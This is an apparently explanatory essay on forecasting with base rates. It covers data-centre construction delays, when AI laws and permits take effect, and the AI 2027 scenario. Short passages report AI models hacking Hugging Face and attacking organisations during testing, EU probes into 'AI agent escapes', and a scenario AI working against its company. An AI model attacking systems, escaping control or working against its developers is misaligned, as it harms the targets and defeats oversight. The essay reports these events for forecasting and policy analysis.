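Sovacool and Ryu found that builders of solar and wind projects learned to reduce overruns after 1976, while builders of nuclear and other thermal plants did not. Solar farms repeat one small unit many times, and a data centre's server halls are similar. But a data-centre campus also needs a large power supply, and it will be a year late if that supply arrives a year after the halls are ready.

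### Waiting for the grid

A new American power plant can't connect to the grid until the grid operator has studied its effects and signed an agreement with the developer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks these requests in an annual report, *Queued Up*. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the July 2026 edition, 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. The remaining 12% was unfinished when the laboratory collected its data, so these projects are censored cases, for which only a minimum duration is known. Even if all of them eventually open, the completion rate will be 25%.

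Projects that are not withdrawn also wait a long time. In the regions with data, the median time in 2025 was well over three years from a request to a signed agreement, and more than five years to commercial operation. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, reports a median of 60 months in the queue in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005.

A developer applying now may have a shorter wait. Plants that opened in 2025 after five years in the queue had applied around 2020, before federal regulators reformed the process. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025. Weak projects are giving up sooner, but this doesn't yet show that good ones are connecting sooner. Waits also vary by region, and Texas connects generators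 fastest, under more flexible rules (pv magazine, 2026).

The laboratory's figures cover power plants. Data-centre developers join a separate queue for large electricity customers, on which there is much less data. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, put the lead time for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own forecasts of data-centre capacity.

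They also report that the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large customers in April 2026, mostly for data centres. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 311 GW of the requested demand is "phantom". That is about three-quarters, roughly the same as the share of generator capacity that developers actually withdrew, although the phantom share is only an estimate. One reason to expect both shares to be high is that a request costs little compared with a power plant or a data centre, so developers file many more than they intend to build.

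### Transformers and turbines

A site with permission to connect still needs equipment. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives delivery times of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. If the campus developer ordered transformers on the day of the announcement, they would arrive between June and October 2029, too late for the campus to meet its deadline of 1 January 2029.

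Introl is a vendor, and its figures are not official statistics. Knuhtsen and colleagues are less specific, reporting waits of more than a year for most critical equipment, but three to five years for one transformer component. They say several major manufacturers, including GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, have already sold three to four years of output on their main equipment lines. They describe waits for gas turbines only as "multiple years". New factories won't help this campus much, because expanding production can take two to three years.

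Big developers get around the wait for equipment by ordering it before they finish designing a site, often with a deposit to hold their place. The announcement date is therefore a poor guide to when the equipment will arrive, so a forecaster should ask the developer when it placed its orders. A developer that has not placed any is very unlikely to meet a 24-month schedule.

### The projects due in 2026

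The most direct evidence about data centres comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a market research firm. In February 2026 it counted about 140 large data centres worldwide due to open that year, with a combined capacity of at least 16 GW. Of that, about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had made no visible progress, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. The firm expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late.

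Sightline's forecast that 30–50% of capacity would be late is lower than its construction figures imply. If 11 of the 16 GW had not started construction by February, and construction takes at least a year, then 69% should miss the December deadline. For only 50% to be late, about 3 GW with no visible construction in February would have to open by December. For only 30% to be late, about 6 GW would. Either Sightline expected some sites to be built very quickly, or it suspected that more were under way than it could see.

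For 2025 there is a result as well as a forecast. Latitude Media (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due that year, about 29, ran late. Wang (2026), the study's author, writes in *Data center outlook* that 26% of expected capacity slipped and that a further 10% of projects quietly moved their opening dates. The two versions would agree only if late projects were about as large as the rest. Between 64% and 74% of projects kept to their dates, depending on whether the quiet changes count as delays.

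Some of the late projects may never open. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports Wang's view that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project has been abandoned. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, perhaps partly because developers rarely announce them.

The forecast for 2026 changed as it quickly spread. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, wrote that only about half of recent projects were meeting their targets. This presents the pessimistic end of the forecast as something that had already happened, and it contradicts the 2025 figures. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, gave the same figures (777 tracked projects, 16 GW and 30% to 50%) and attributed them to a firm called Currence. A forecaster who treated this as a second study would count the same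 evidence twice.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the forecast. They argue that Sightline's list leans towards large, publicly announced projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be late, and that much of the 11 GW was never going to open in 2026. Over six months, their own end-of-year forecast had moved by about 1% for data centres that the largest North American cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and lease out. They add that the top two cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. The comparison with Sightline's 5 GW, which was due in 2026, is fair only if all of this capacity was due that year too.

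An unchanged forecast also doesn't show whether a project will be on time. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that they had "successfully predicted" how much power the cloud company CoreWeave would have by the end of 2026. Their prediction matched the company's own guidance, but nobody could yet know whether CoreWeave would meet it.

### How 2026 turned out

Late projects cannot be fully counted until the year ends, but evidence from later in 2026 points towards the upper end of Sightline's range for announced capacity. In June the investment bank Jefferies found that construction had begun on only half of the American capacity due in 2026, according to the Russian ServerNews article *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД, которые должны заработать* (2026). With normal construction times, a site that had not started by June would not open by December. The objection about speculative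 announcements also applies to the Jefferies figure.

In October, Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026) reported that developers or authorities had delayed, withdrawn or blocked at least 47 large American projects that year. That number can't serve as a base rate without the total number of projects.

Data-centre capacity can grow quickly even when a third or a half of individual projects miss their dates. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) estimated from satellite images that 58 GW of American capacity was under construction in November, about twice as much as a year earlier, with 65 GW already operating. Developers started 8.4 GW in the third quarter, down from a record 11.7 GW in the second. A record year for construction is therefore weak evidence that a particular campus will open on time.

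Estimates of data-centre capacity under construction vary widely by source. Cleanview's figures imply about 29 GW in late 2025, while the property firm CBRE counted 5.99 GW at the end of that year, according to Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?* CBRE probably covers a narrower part of the market. Dividing one firm's completed capacity by another's planned capacity would give a meaningless completion rate.

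### Where the count starts

"Planned capacity" can refer to projects at different stages. Announced capacity may exist only in a press release, permitted capacity has its approvals, capacity under construction has workers on site, and energised capacity has power. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data centre, while Latitude Media says it takes more than a year to get from permits to power. A promise to deliver in 24 months is therefore very ambitious when the developer is just buying land, but comfortable once the project has its permits.

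The later the count starts, the better the record looks, because the weakest projects have already dropped out.

| Where the count starts | Source | Share that opens |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants' requests to join the grid, 2000–2020 | *Queued Up*, from the American Public Power Association | 13% of capacity by the end of 2025 |
| Power plants with a signed grid agreement | The same | Less than 60% |
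| American data-centre capacity announced for 2027–2030 | Forecast by Rystad Energy | 40% by the end of 2030 |
| Data centres due in 2025 | Sightline Climate | 64% to 74% on schedule |

The third row comes from Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Rystad expects 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for those four years. Other estimates are similar but use different definitions. Goldman Sachs expects 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*), while analysts at Bernstein call about 35% of the American pipeline credible.

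Developers have announced 109 GW for 2027 and 2028, the two years in which the campus is supposed to be built. Excluding the 49 GW that Rystad expects from later plans, its forecast includes 72 GW of this announced capacity, or about two-thirds. Rystad also says that slow construction will push nearly a third of the expected capacity past its planned year. Roughly 44% of the announced capacity would then open in the year its developers promised.

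About half of the 109 GW is under construction or has a roof on. If all of that gets finished, only about 17 GW of the other 55 GW will open by the end of 2030. So a project that has not started has about a one-in-three chance of opening by then, and a lower chance of opening on time. This is rough arithmetic on one firm's forecast, and it treats each gigawatt as a project. But it shows that a forecaster could get 44% or less than 33% from the same pipeline, depending on whether construction has begun.

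Projects built in phases cause a similar problem. A developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW site with only the first 50 MW due in 2026. Some trackers listed the whole 1.2 GW as due that year, which exaggerates the delay. A tracker that counted the site as open once the first 50 MW were running would understate it. The campus question is about the full 1 GW, so she can't use an on-time rate based on first phases.

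### Fast builds

Even a data centre that is built quickly can finish late. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius the first 50 megawatts of a campus in New Jersey within four months. DataOne used precast concrete and assembled much of the building in factories. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that the 50 megawatts were complete in January or February 2026, after ten or eleven months, which they call very fast by the industry's standards.

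It was also very late, with a delay ratio of about 2.6. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than building the shell. By mid-December 2025, about 25 of the 100 megawatts promised for the end of the year had power.

A project can be built quickly and still finish late if its developer promised an even faster schedule. A forecaster should therefore look at actual durations as well as delay ratios (actual duration divided by promised duration). If comparable campuses usually take 30 months whatever their developers promise, a campus promised in 24 months will probably also take about 30, and multiplying the 24 months by an average delay ratio will only add noise.

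xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, saved time on the first of its Colossus sites by converting a warehouse, so it did not have to put up a new building. Knuhtsen and colleagues think it probably also bought transformers and circuit breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan, which would have avoided some of the queue at Western suppliers. These are real advantages, but another developer can copy them only if it has a suitable building and is willing to buy from China.

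On-site generation is the most important shortcut for a 1 GW campus because it can replace years of waiting for the grid. It is still uncommon, and Latitude Media reports that only 3% of the data centres due in 2026 planned to rely entirely on their own power. But sites that generate some or all of their own power account for nearly half the capacity in Sightline's database, because a few of them are very large. The approach is popular for the largest campuses, but few of these have been finished, so there is little record to learn from.

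Off-grid power also brings its own delays. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a campus in New Mexico, Project Jupiter, that would avoid the queue for the grid by running on gas. It was publicly scheduled to operate by the end of 2026. They first proposed turbines, then switched to fuel cells in April 2026 when the turbines could not get permits in time. Both needed gas from a pipeline that had not been built. After state officials refused the pipeline a route across public land and federal regulators opened a full review, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power to 2029. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle later issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially from the delay.

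A collection of fast builds proves that such speeds are possible, but it can't show how often developers achieve them, because people write about these sites for their speed. If journalists covered only the fastest of the ten invented campuses, their readers would know of just one project, which finished early. A ranking of the largest operating campuses, such as the one kept by the research group Epoch AI, has a related problem, because it can show how long those campuses took but omits any that haven't been built.

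OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, is among the best-known large AI builds, but the two companies dropped a plan to expand it from 1.2 GW to 2 GW, according to Powerstack (2026). The same site could therefore appear on both a list of successes and a list of cancellations. To get a base rate, a forecaster has to record every project developers announced in a given period, before knowing how any of them ended, and then follow them all.

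### The records closest to the campus

Large data centres with a known stage of development are the best match. If the developer already has land, a power supply, permits and equipment on order, Sightline's 2025 record is a reasonable starting point, but its 64% to 74% is probably too high. The projects due in 2026 averaged only about 115 MW, so a 1 GW campus is nearly nine times as large. Wang also thinks that developers planned the 2025 projects under easier conditions, before the worst shortages of labour and equipment.

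If the developer has only announced the campus, Rystad's figures for projects that have not started are the closer match, and they suggest a chance of being on time well below one in three. The invented record's 20% is plausible for such a campus but would be too pessimistic for one that already had workers on site when it was announced.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree about almost everything else, but both find more delays among first-time developers, who are building almost half of the American pipeline. This gives a forecaster some evidence for adjusting the base rate up or down according to the developer's experience, though neither firm gives separate on-time rates for new and experienced developers.

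*Queued Up* applies directly if a data-centre campus depends on a new power plant that must join the grid, and the nuclear record applies if that plant is a reactor. If the campus connects as an ordinary customer, the date in its agreement with the utility is better evidence than either record, provided the forecaster also checks how often that utility has met such dates.

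## Forecasting when laws, permits and regulatory duties take effect

Governments control part of the campus schedule. The developer may need a federal environmental review or a reactor licence, and legislators may change the rules before the campus opens. A forecaster can use base rates for these decisions too, but many bills and applications fail, and many others are still pending when she counts them.

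### Four dates for one law

People often write that a law "takes effect" without saying whether they mean the date it is proposed, the date a legislature adopts it, the date its duties begin to apply, or the date an authority first acts against a violator. Years can pass between one date and the next.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first provisions applied from 2 February 2025. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until a year later. A forecaster asked when the EU will regulate AI models could therefore defend 2024, 2025 or 2026, or a later date if the question means the first fine.

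### Bills that never pass

Forecasting with a delay ratio assumes that the event will eventually happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all bills of a certain kind eventually become law, and that 60% of those pass within three years. A new bill of that kind then has a 30% chance of passing within three years (0.5 × 0.6). A forecaster who studied only enacted laws would say 60%, because her records would include none of the failures.

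Permits can also fail at a late stage. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees federal environmental reviews, found 108 cases in which an agency prepared a full impact statement but issued no decision. These statements took five years on average (*CEQ EIS Timelines Report*, 2018).

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that each year, 10% of comparable pending bills pass. The chance that a bill is still pending after three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so its chance of passing within three years is 27%. Adding 10% three times gives 30%, which is slightly too high because a bill that passed in the first year can't pass again in the second.

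A constant hazard rate is a simplification. At 10% a year, 88% of bills would pass within 20 years and all would pass eventually, but a bill in the US Congress expires at the end of a two-year term and its sponsors have to start again. The rate can also rise as a deadline approaches. If the forecaster expects a rate of 5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 30% in the third, she multiplies the chances of failure in the same way, and the chance of passage within three years is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 40%.

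### Cases that are still pending

To estimate a hazard rate, she needs to know how to treat unfinished cases. Suppose ten developers applied for the same permit. Two received it in their first year. Three of the other eight applied exactly a year ago, so nobody knows yet whether they will receive it in their second year. The remaining five applied at least two years ago, and two of them received the permit in their second year.

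Suppose that four of ten permit applications were granted, all within two years, and the other six are pending. A forecaster who counts only the finished applications would conclude that a new applicant is certain to get a permit within two years. If she counts every pending application as a failure, the chance is four in ten. Both estimates are wrong, because the first ignores three applications that have already been pending for two years, and the second counts three more recent ones as failures before their two years are up.

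Like the power plants still waiting in the grid queue, these three are censored cases. They count toward the first year, when two out of ten succeeded, but not the second, when two out of five did. The yearly hazard rates are 20% and 40%, so the chance of a permit within two years is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%. Statisticians call this survival analysis. It assumes recent applicants will do about as well in their second year as earlier ones did, which may be wrong if the rules have changed.

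A withdrawn application has a known outcome, so it is not a censored case. If a forecaster drops withdrawn applications from the count along with pending ones, she treats them as if they could still succeed, and her estimate of the success rate will be too high.

### When something has never happened

A record of no events in ten years gives a hazard rate of zero, which is too low for most things that could happen. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, the same adjustment that raised the campus estimate from 20% to 25%. If an event has not happened in *N* years, its estimated chance of happening in the next year is 1/(*N* + 2).

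Suppose a state has gone ten years without passing a law to limit the electricity that data centres use. Laplace's rule gives such a law a 1/12 chance next year. If it doesn't pass, the chance falls to 1/13 for the following year, because another year without a law is further evidence that the event is rare. The chance of no law in the next five years is

11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 × 14/15 × 15/16 = 11/16

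and the chance of a law is 1 − 11/16, or 31%.

This figure depends partly on the unit of time. If she treats the ten years as two five-year periods, the chance of a law in the next five years is 25%. If she counts in months, it is 33%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a formula whose answer is the same in any unit. If nothing has happened in a period *T*, the chance that nothing happens in a further period *t* is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). After ten years without a law, the chance of none in the next five is 67%, so the chance of a law is 33%.

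Their formula also applies when such events have already happened. If *S* events occurred in a fixed period of *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years is (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S*+1). Two such laws in the past ten years would imply a 70% chance of at least one more in the next five. But if she started counting in the year of the first law, that law was bound to be in her sample, so it is not evidence about the rate. The exponent is then −*S*, and the chance of another law falls to 56%.

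The assumption about the first year matters more than the unit of time. Before any evidence arrives, Laplace's rule gives the event a 50% chance of happening in its first year. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this usually makes unprecedented events look too likely. It recommends choosing a realistic first-year chance from similar cases, or from common sense if there are none. If that chance is 1/*M*, the chance after *N* years without the event is 1/(*N* + *M*). (The post prints an extra 2 in the denominator, which doesn't fit its own definition of *M*.)

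The date when counting begins matters just as much. The first three rows of the table change only the first-year chance, and the last two change only the starting point.

| First-year chance | Years without the event | Chance in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace) | 10 | 31% |
| 10% | 10 | 21% |
| 2% | 10 | 8% |
| 50% | 5 | 45% |
| 50% | 30 | 14% |

Counting should begin when the event became much more likely. For a law on data centres' electricity use, the founding of the state is too early, but a forecaster could defend several dates in the past thirty years. The post suggests averaging the answers from such dates. For dates 5, 10 and 30 years ago, the average is 30%.

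None of these versions accounts for outside events that raise the chance over time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A forecaster who thinks this will also influence state legislators should use a higher rate for 2027 than the ten quiet years imply.

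### How the EU moved its own deadline

The AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025 and the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

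| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users about AI systems and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
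| Ban on AI "nudification" and child sexual abuse material | None (new in 2026) | 2 December 2026 |

Forecasters can also calculate delay ratios for laws. The EU originally allowed 24 months from the Act's entry into force for high-risk uses and now allows 40, a ratio of about 1.7. For regulated products, it extended the period from 36 months to 48, a ratio of about 1.3. Both ratios are minimums, because neither date has arrived and the EU could postpone them again.

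The European Union regulation says the duties were postponed because technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late and member states were slow to set up their national authorities. A simple ban depends less on standards and authorities. The "nudification" ban applied less than five months after the EU adopted it, although the Commission's guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until January, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This suggests that duties that need new standards belong in a separate reference class from plain bans, though the evidence is a handful of duties in one law.

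Businesses now want to know whether the December 2027 date will hold. The European Commission first proposed linking the dates for the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates. Legal 500 concludes that companies should not plan on a further extension. That may be good advice for companies, but it is weak evidence for a forecaster, because the earlier date of 2 August 2026 was also fixed and was still postponed.

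The state of preparations is better evidence. By November 2026 Germany had named its supervisory authorities, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), and the Commission was collecting comments on a template for one of the high-risk assessments. The Commission's guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release isn't due until September 2027, only three months before the first duties apply.

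The legislative calendar also makes another delay less likely. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a second postponement by late March 2027 for it to enter into force before the December deadline.

In November 2025, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* also postponed the date when a 2024 amendment to the rules on chemicals would apply. But two postponed laws don't give a base rate, because nobody has counted the comparable laws that kept their dates. A one-in-four chance of a second postponement seems a defensible starting estimate, as long as the forecaster treats it as a judgement.

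### From powers to penalties

In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the AI Act was "fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), although the high-risk duties were still more than a year away. He was answering a question about AI models, over which the Commission had gained new powers on 2 August. It can evaluate them, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before those powers began, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

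By then the Commission had a reason to use them. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for information, and sent more questions in November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission always starts by requesting information but that investigations can follow (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

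Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources in early December as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The Act exempts some research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents.

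A question about "first enforcement" therefore has to specify which step counts. Enforcement has already begun if an information request is enough. For a first fine, the precedent is the Digital Services Act, another EU law that the Commission enforces itself. The largest platforms had to comply with it from August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings that December, against X, and fined the company in December 2025. The reported plans for OpenAI and Anthropic fit the same schedule so far, and a similar gap would put a first fine around the end of 2028. This estimate rests on one precedent, and the Commission may close the cases without a fine.

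### Start dates in American states

American state laws often contain a fixed start date. Illinois adopted rules on AI in employment in August 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May 2024, Colorado adopted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, with a start date of 1 February 2026. It has postponed that date more than once, first in August 2025, to 30 June 2026.

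Colorado's law, like the postponed part of the AI Act, sets broad duties for companies that use AI in decisions about jobs and loans. Three states are too few to show that such duties are more likely to be delayed, but a forecaster with a larger sample could reasonably separate the laws that impose them from those that don't. For a law with a fixed date, the forecaster should look for a bill to amend it, a lawsuit to block it and any regulations that officials still have to write. If there are none, the date in the law is the best estimate.

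### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. The longest of these studies is the environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. The share that took two years or less rose from 24% to 41%.

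Some reviews take far longer. Of the 1,903 statements finished between 2010 and 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. If the campus needed a full statement before construction could start, a review of median length would use up the whole 24 months. Even if construction took only 12 months, the review would have to finish within a year, and only 118 of the 1,903 (6%) did.

About 99% of federal environmental analyses take a shorter form than the full statement, and a campus on private land may need no federal review. The council cites an average of 9.6 months for the Transportation Department's environmental assessments, the middle level of review. But that average covers only assessments that began and finished between 2021 and 2023. It leaves out those still unfinished at the end of 2023, so the true average is probably longer.

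The council groups full statements by the year they finished, so the 2024 figures include many reviews that began before recent reforms. It warns that the full effect of the reforms will not appear in the data for several years, and suggests survival analysis to measure it sooner. The data also exclude the withdrawn statements the council knew of.

The rules have changed a great deal since. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) reports that the law now limits agencies to one year for an environmental assessment and two for a full environmental impact statement, or three for extraordinarily complex actions. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* (2026) attributes the faster pace of the Trump administration's permitting changes to two court rulings. One struck down the Council on Environmental Quality's earlier rules because the council is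 not a regulatory agency. The other, by the Supreme Court, narrowed what agencies must review.

The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) counts 195 new categorical exclusions, which are types of action that need no detailed study. It also says the Interior Department can use emergency procedures to permit energy and critical-mineral projects in under 28 days. This is the government's account of its own programme, and it describes what the procedures allow rather than how long a typical review now takes. E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint* describes one assessment that the department finished in 14 days, which shows that such speed is possible but not that it is common.

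The forecaster has to find out which procedure applies to the campus. A gas plant on federal land might qualify for the emergency procedures. A data hall would not count as an energy project, though the White House also cites an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centres. If either route is open, the record for 2010 to 2024 is probably too pessimistic. That record still matters if opponents sue and a court sends a hurried review back to the agency.

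### Nuclear licences

A developer who plans to power a campus with a new reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the commission received the application in March 2008 and issued the licences in February 2012, just under four years later. The first of the reactors began commercial operation in July 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. An 18-month review at Vogtle would have saved about two and a half of the more than fifteen years between application and commercial operation.

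Licensing the reactor in 18 months would still use three-quarters of the campus schedule before major construction could begin. A new reactor is therefore very unlikely to help the campus open by 1 January 2029, even if the commission meets its new limit.

### When governments move fast

Governments sometimes act much faster than a forecaster would expect from these records. In December 2020 the American drug regulator authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the companies applied, whereas a standard review takes about ten months. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public.

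Neither case required new legislation. The drug regulator already had the power to authorise products in an emergency, and it had followed the vaccine trials before the application arrived. The accord is voluntary, so the government only had to persuade the companies to sign. A forecaster in September would have been right to expect some kind of official response, but not new binding rules.

Urgency justifies changing the reference class if it changes the procedure. The vaccine belongs with other emergency decisions made under existing powers, and ordinary drug reviews are a poor guide to how long it should take. A bill that its sponsors call urgent still has to go through committees and votes, so it belongs with other bills unless urgent bills have passed faster in the past.

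As with fast data-centre builds, the forecaster has to count every comparable emergency, including those that led to hearings and letters but no decision. The attacks by AI agents in July 2026 would count as one case with a mixed result, because they led to a voluntary accord within months, while the EU was still officially asking questions in December.

Policy that passes quickly can also cause delays. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act, and its main effect was to postpone duties. Texas's pause on grid approvals for data centres also means a later opening for developers waiting for approval.

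If the campus were in Texas and a pause lasted six months (an assumed figure), the delay would depend on what else the developer was waiting for. A campus that lacked only its grid approval would open six months later, while one whose transformers were not due for another year might lose no time.

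## Turning a scenario of rapid automation into probabilities

The colleague who expects AI to bring the campus forward to 1 September 2028 hasn't given a probability, so no one can yet compare his scenario with the 20% from past projects.

*AI 2027* is a good scenario to practise on because its team published their models, argued with critics in public and changed their numbers several times.

### Possible, most likely, or even odds

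An author who puts a date in a scenario may mean only that things could happen that fast. The author may instead mean that the date is the most likely one (the mode), or that the event is as likely to come before it as after (the median).

The most likely year for an event, the mode, can still have a low probability. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 48% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 72% chance that the event happens after that. The median falls in 2029. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because something expected soon can arrive only a few years early but decades late.

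*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes different kinds of claims about different things. Its preface calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, which is a claim about possibility. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the AI Futures Project's web edition explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. However, they describe the pace of events within 2027 as "roughly our median guess" and think it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the story's year of progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

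In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, said that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so the date did not start out as a mode. He also said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through specific ones is useful even when each is improbable.

### From coding to factories

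The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company slightly ahead of its rivals. It trains AI systems mainly to do AI research and uses each one to build the next. In early 2026, these systems multiply OpenBrain's rate of progress by 1.5, so it makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier rises to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September.

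The multiplier applies only to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to them. The other half comes from adding computing power, which the multiplier does not speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. The scenario also allows for bottlenecks and diminishing returns. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times faster than normal, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster.

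The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company. In one, a committee votes six to four to keep using the AI, and in the other, the company slows down.

The claims about factories come from the first ending. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the usual regulations do not apply. Existing factories switch to making robots, which help build more factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster.

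These robots would hardly help the campus even if the whole scenario came true. Their production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028, when the campus should already be finished. The colleague's argument depends only on an early, much less dramatic part of the scenario, in which AI does the office work on construction projects.

### Why past technology may be a poor guide

The strongest argument in *AI 2027* against extrapolating from the past is that AI systems could take over AI research. People developed every technology in the historical record, so past rates of progress reflect how many researchers there were and how fast they worked. If AI systems do the research instead, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and extrapolating from past rates will underestimate the speed of progress.

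AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* answers the charge of relying on straight lines by calling them "a great place for a forecast to start". The scenario's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the team raises those trends to allow for AI's contribution to research, and says this makes the later part of the story much less predictable.

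The AI Futures Project points out that countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, and expects superintelligent managers to convert factories faster. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, but a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Economic growth has also accelerated by several orders of magnitude over human history. The project thinks it could do so again, and in its scenario growth speeds up by a factor of about 30 within a few years.

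The historical point is a good one, because a forecaster who extrapolated growth from the centuries before the steam engine would have missed the Industrial Revolution. It shows that growth can accelerate, but not when or by how much. The car factory is a weaker comparison, because a factory that has produced its own weight in cars has not built another factory. Its suppliers of steel, chips and machine tools would also have to expand at the same speed.

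### The models behind the date

The scenario's first big step is the "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two models to estimate when the leading company would have one.

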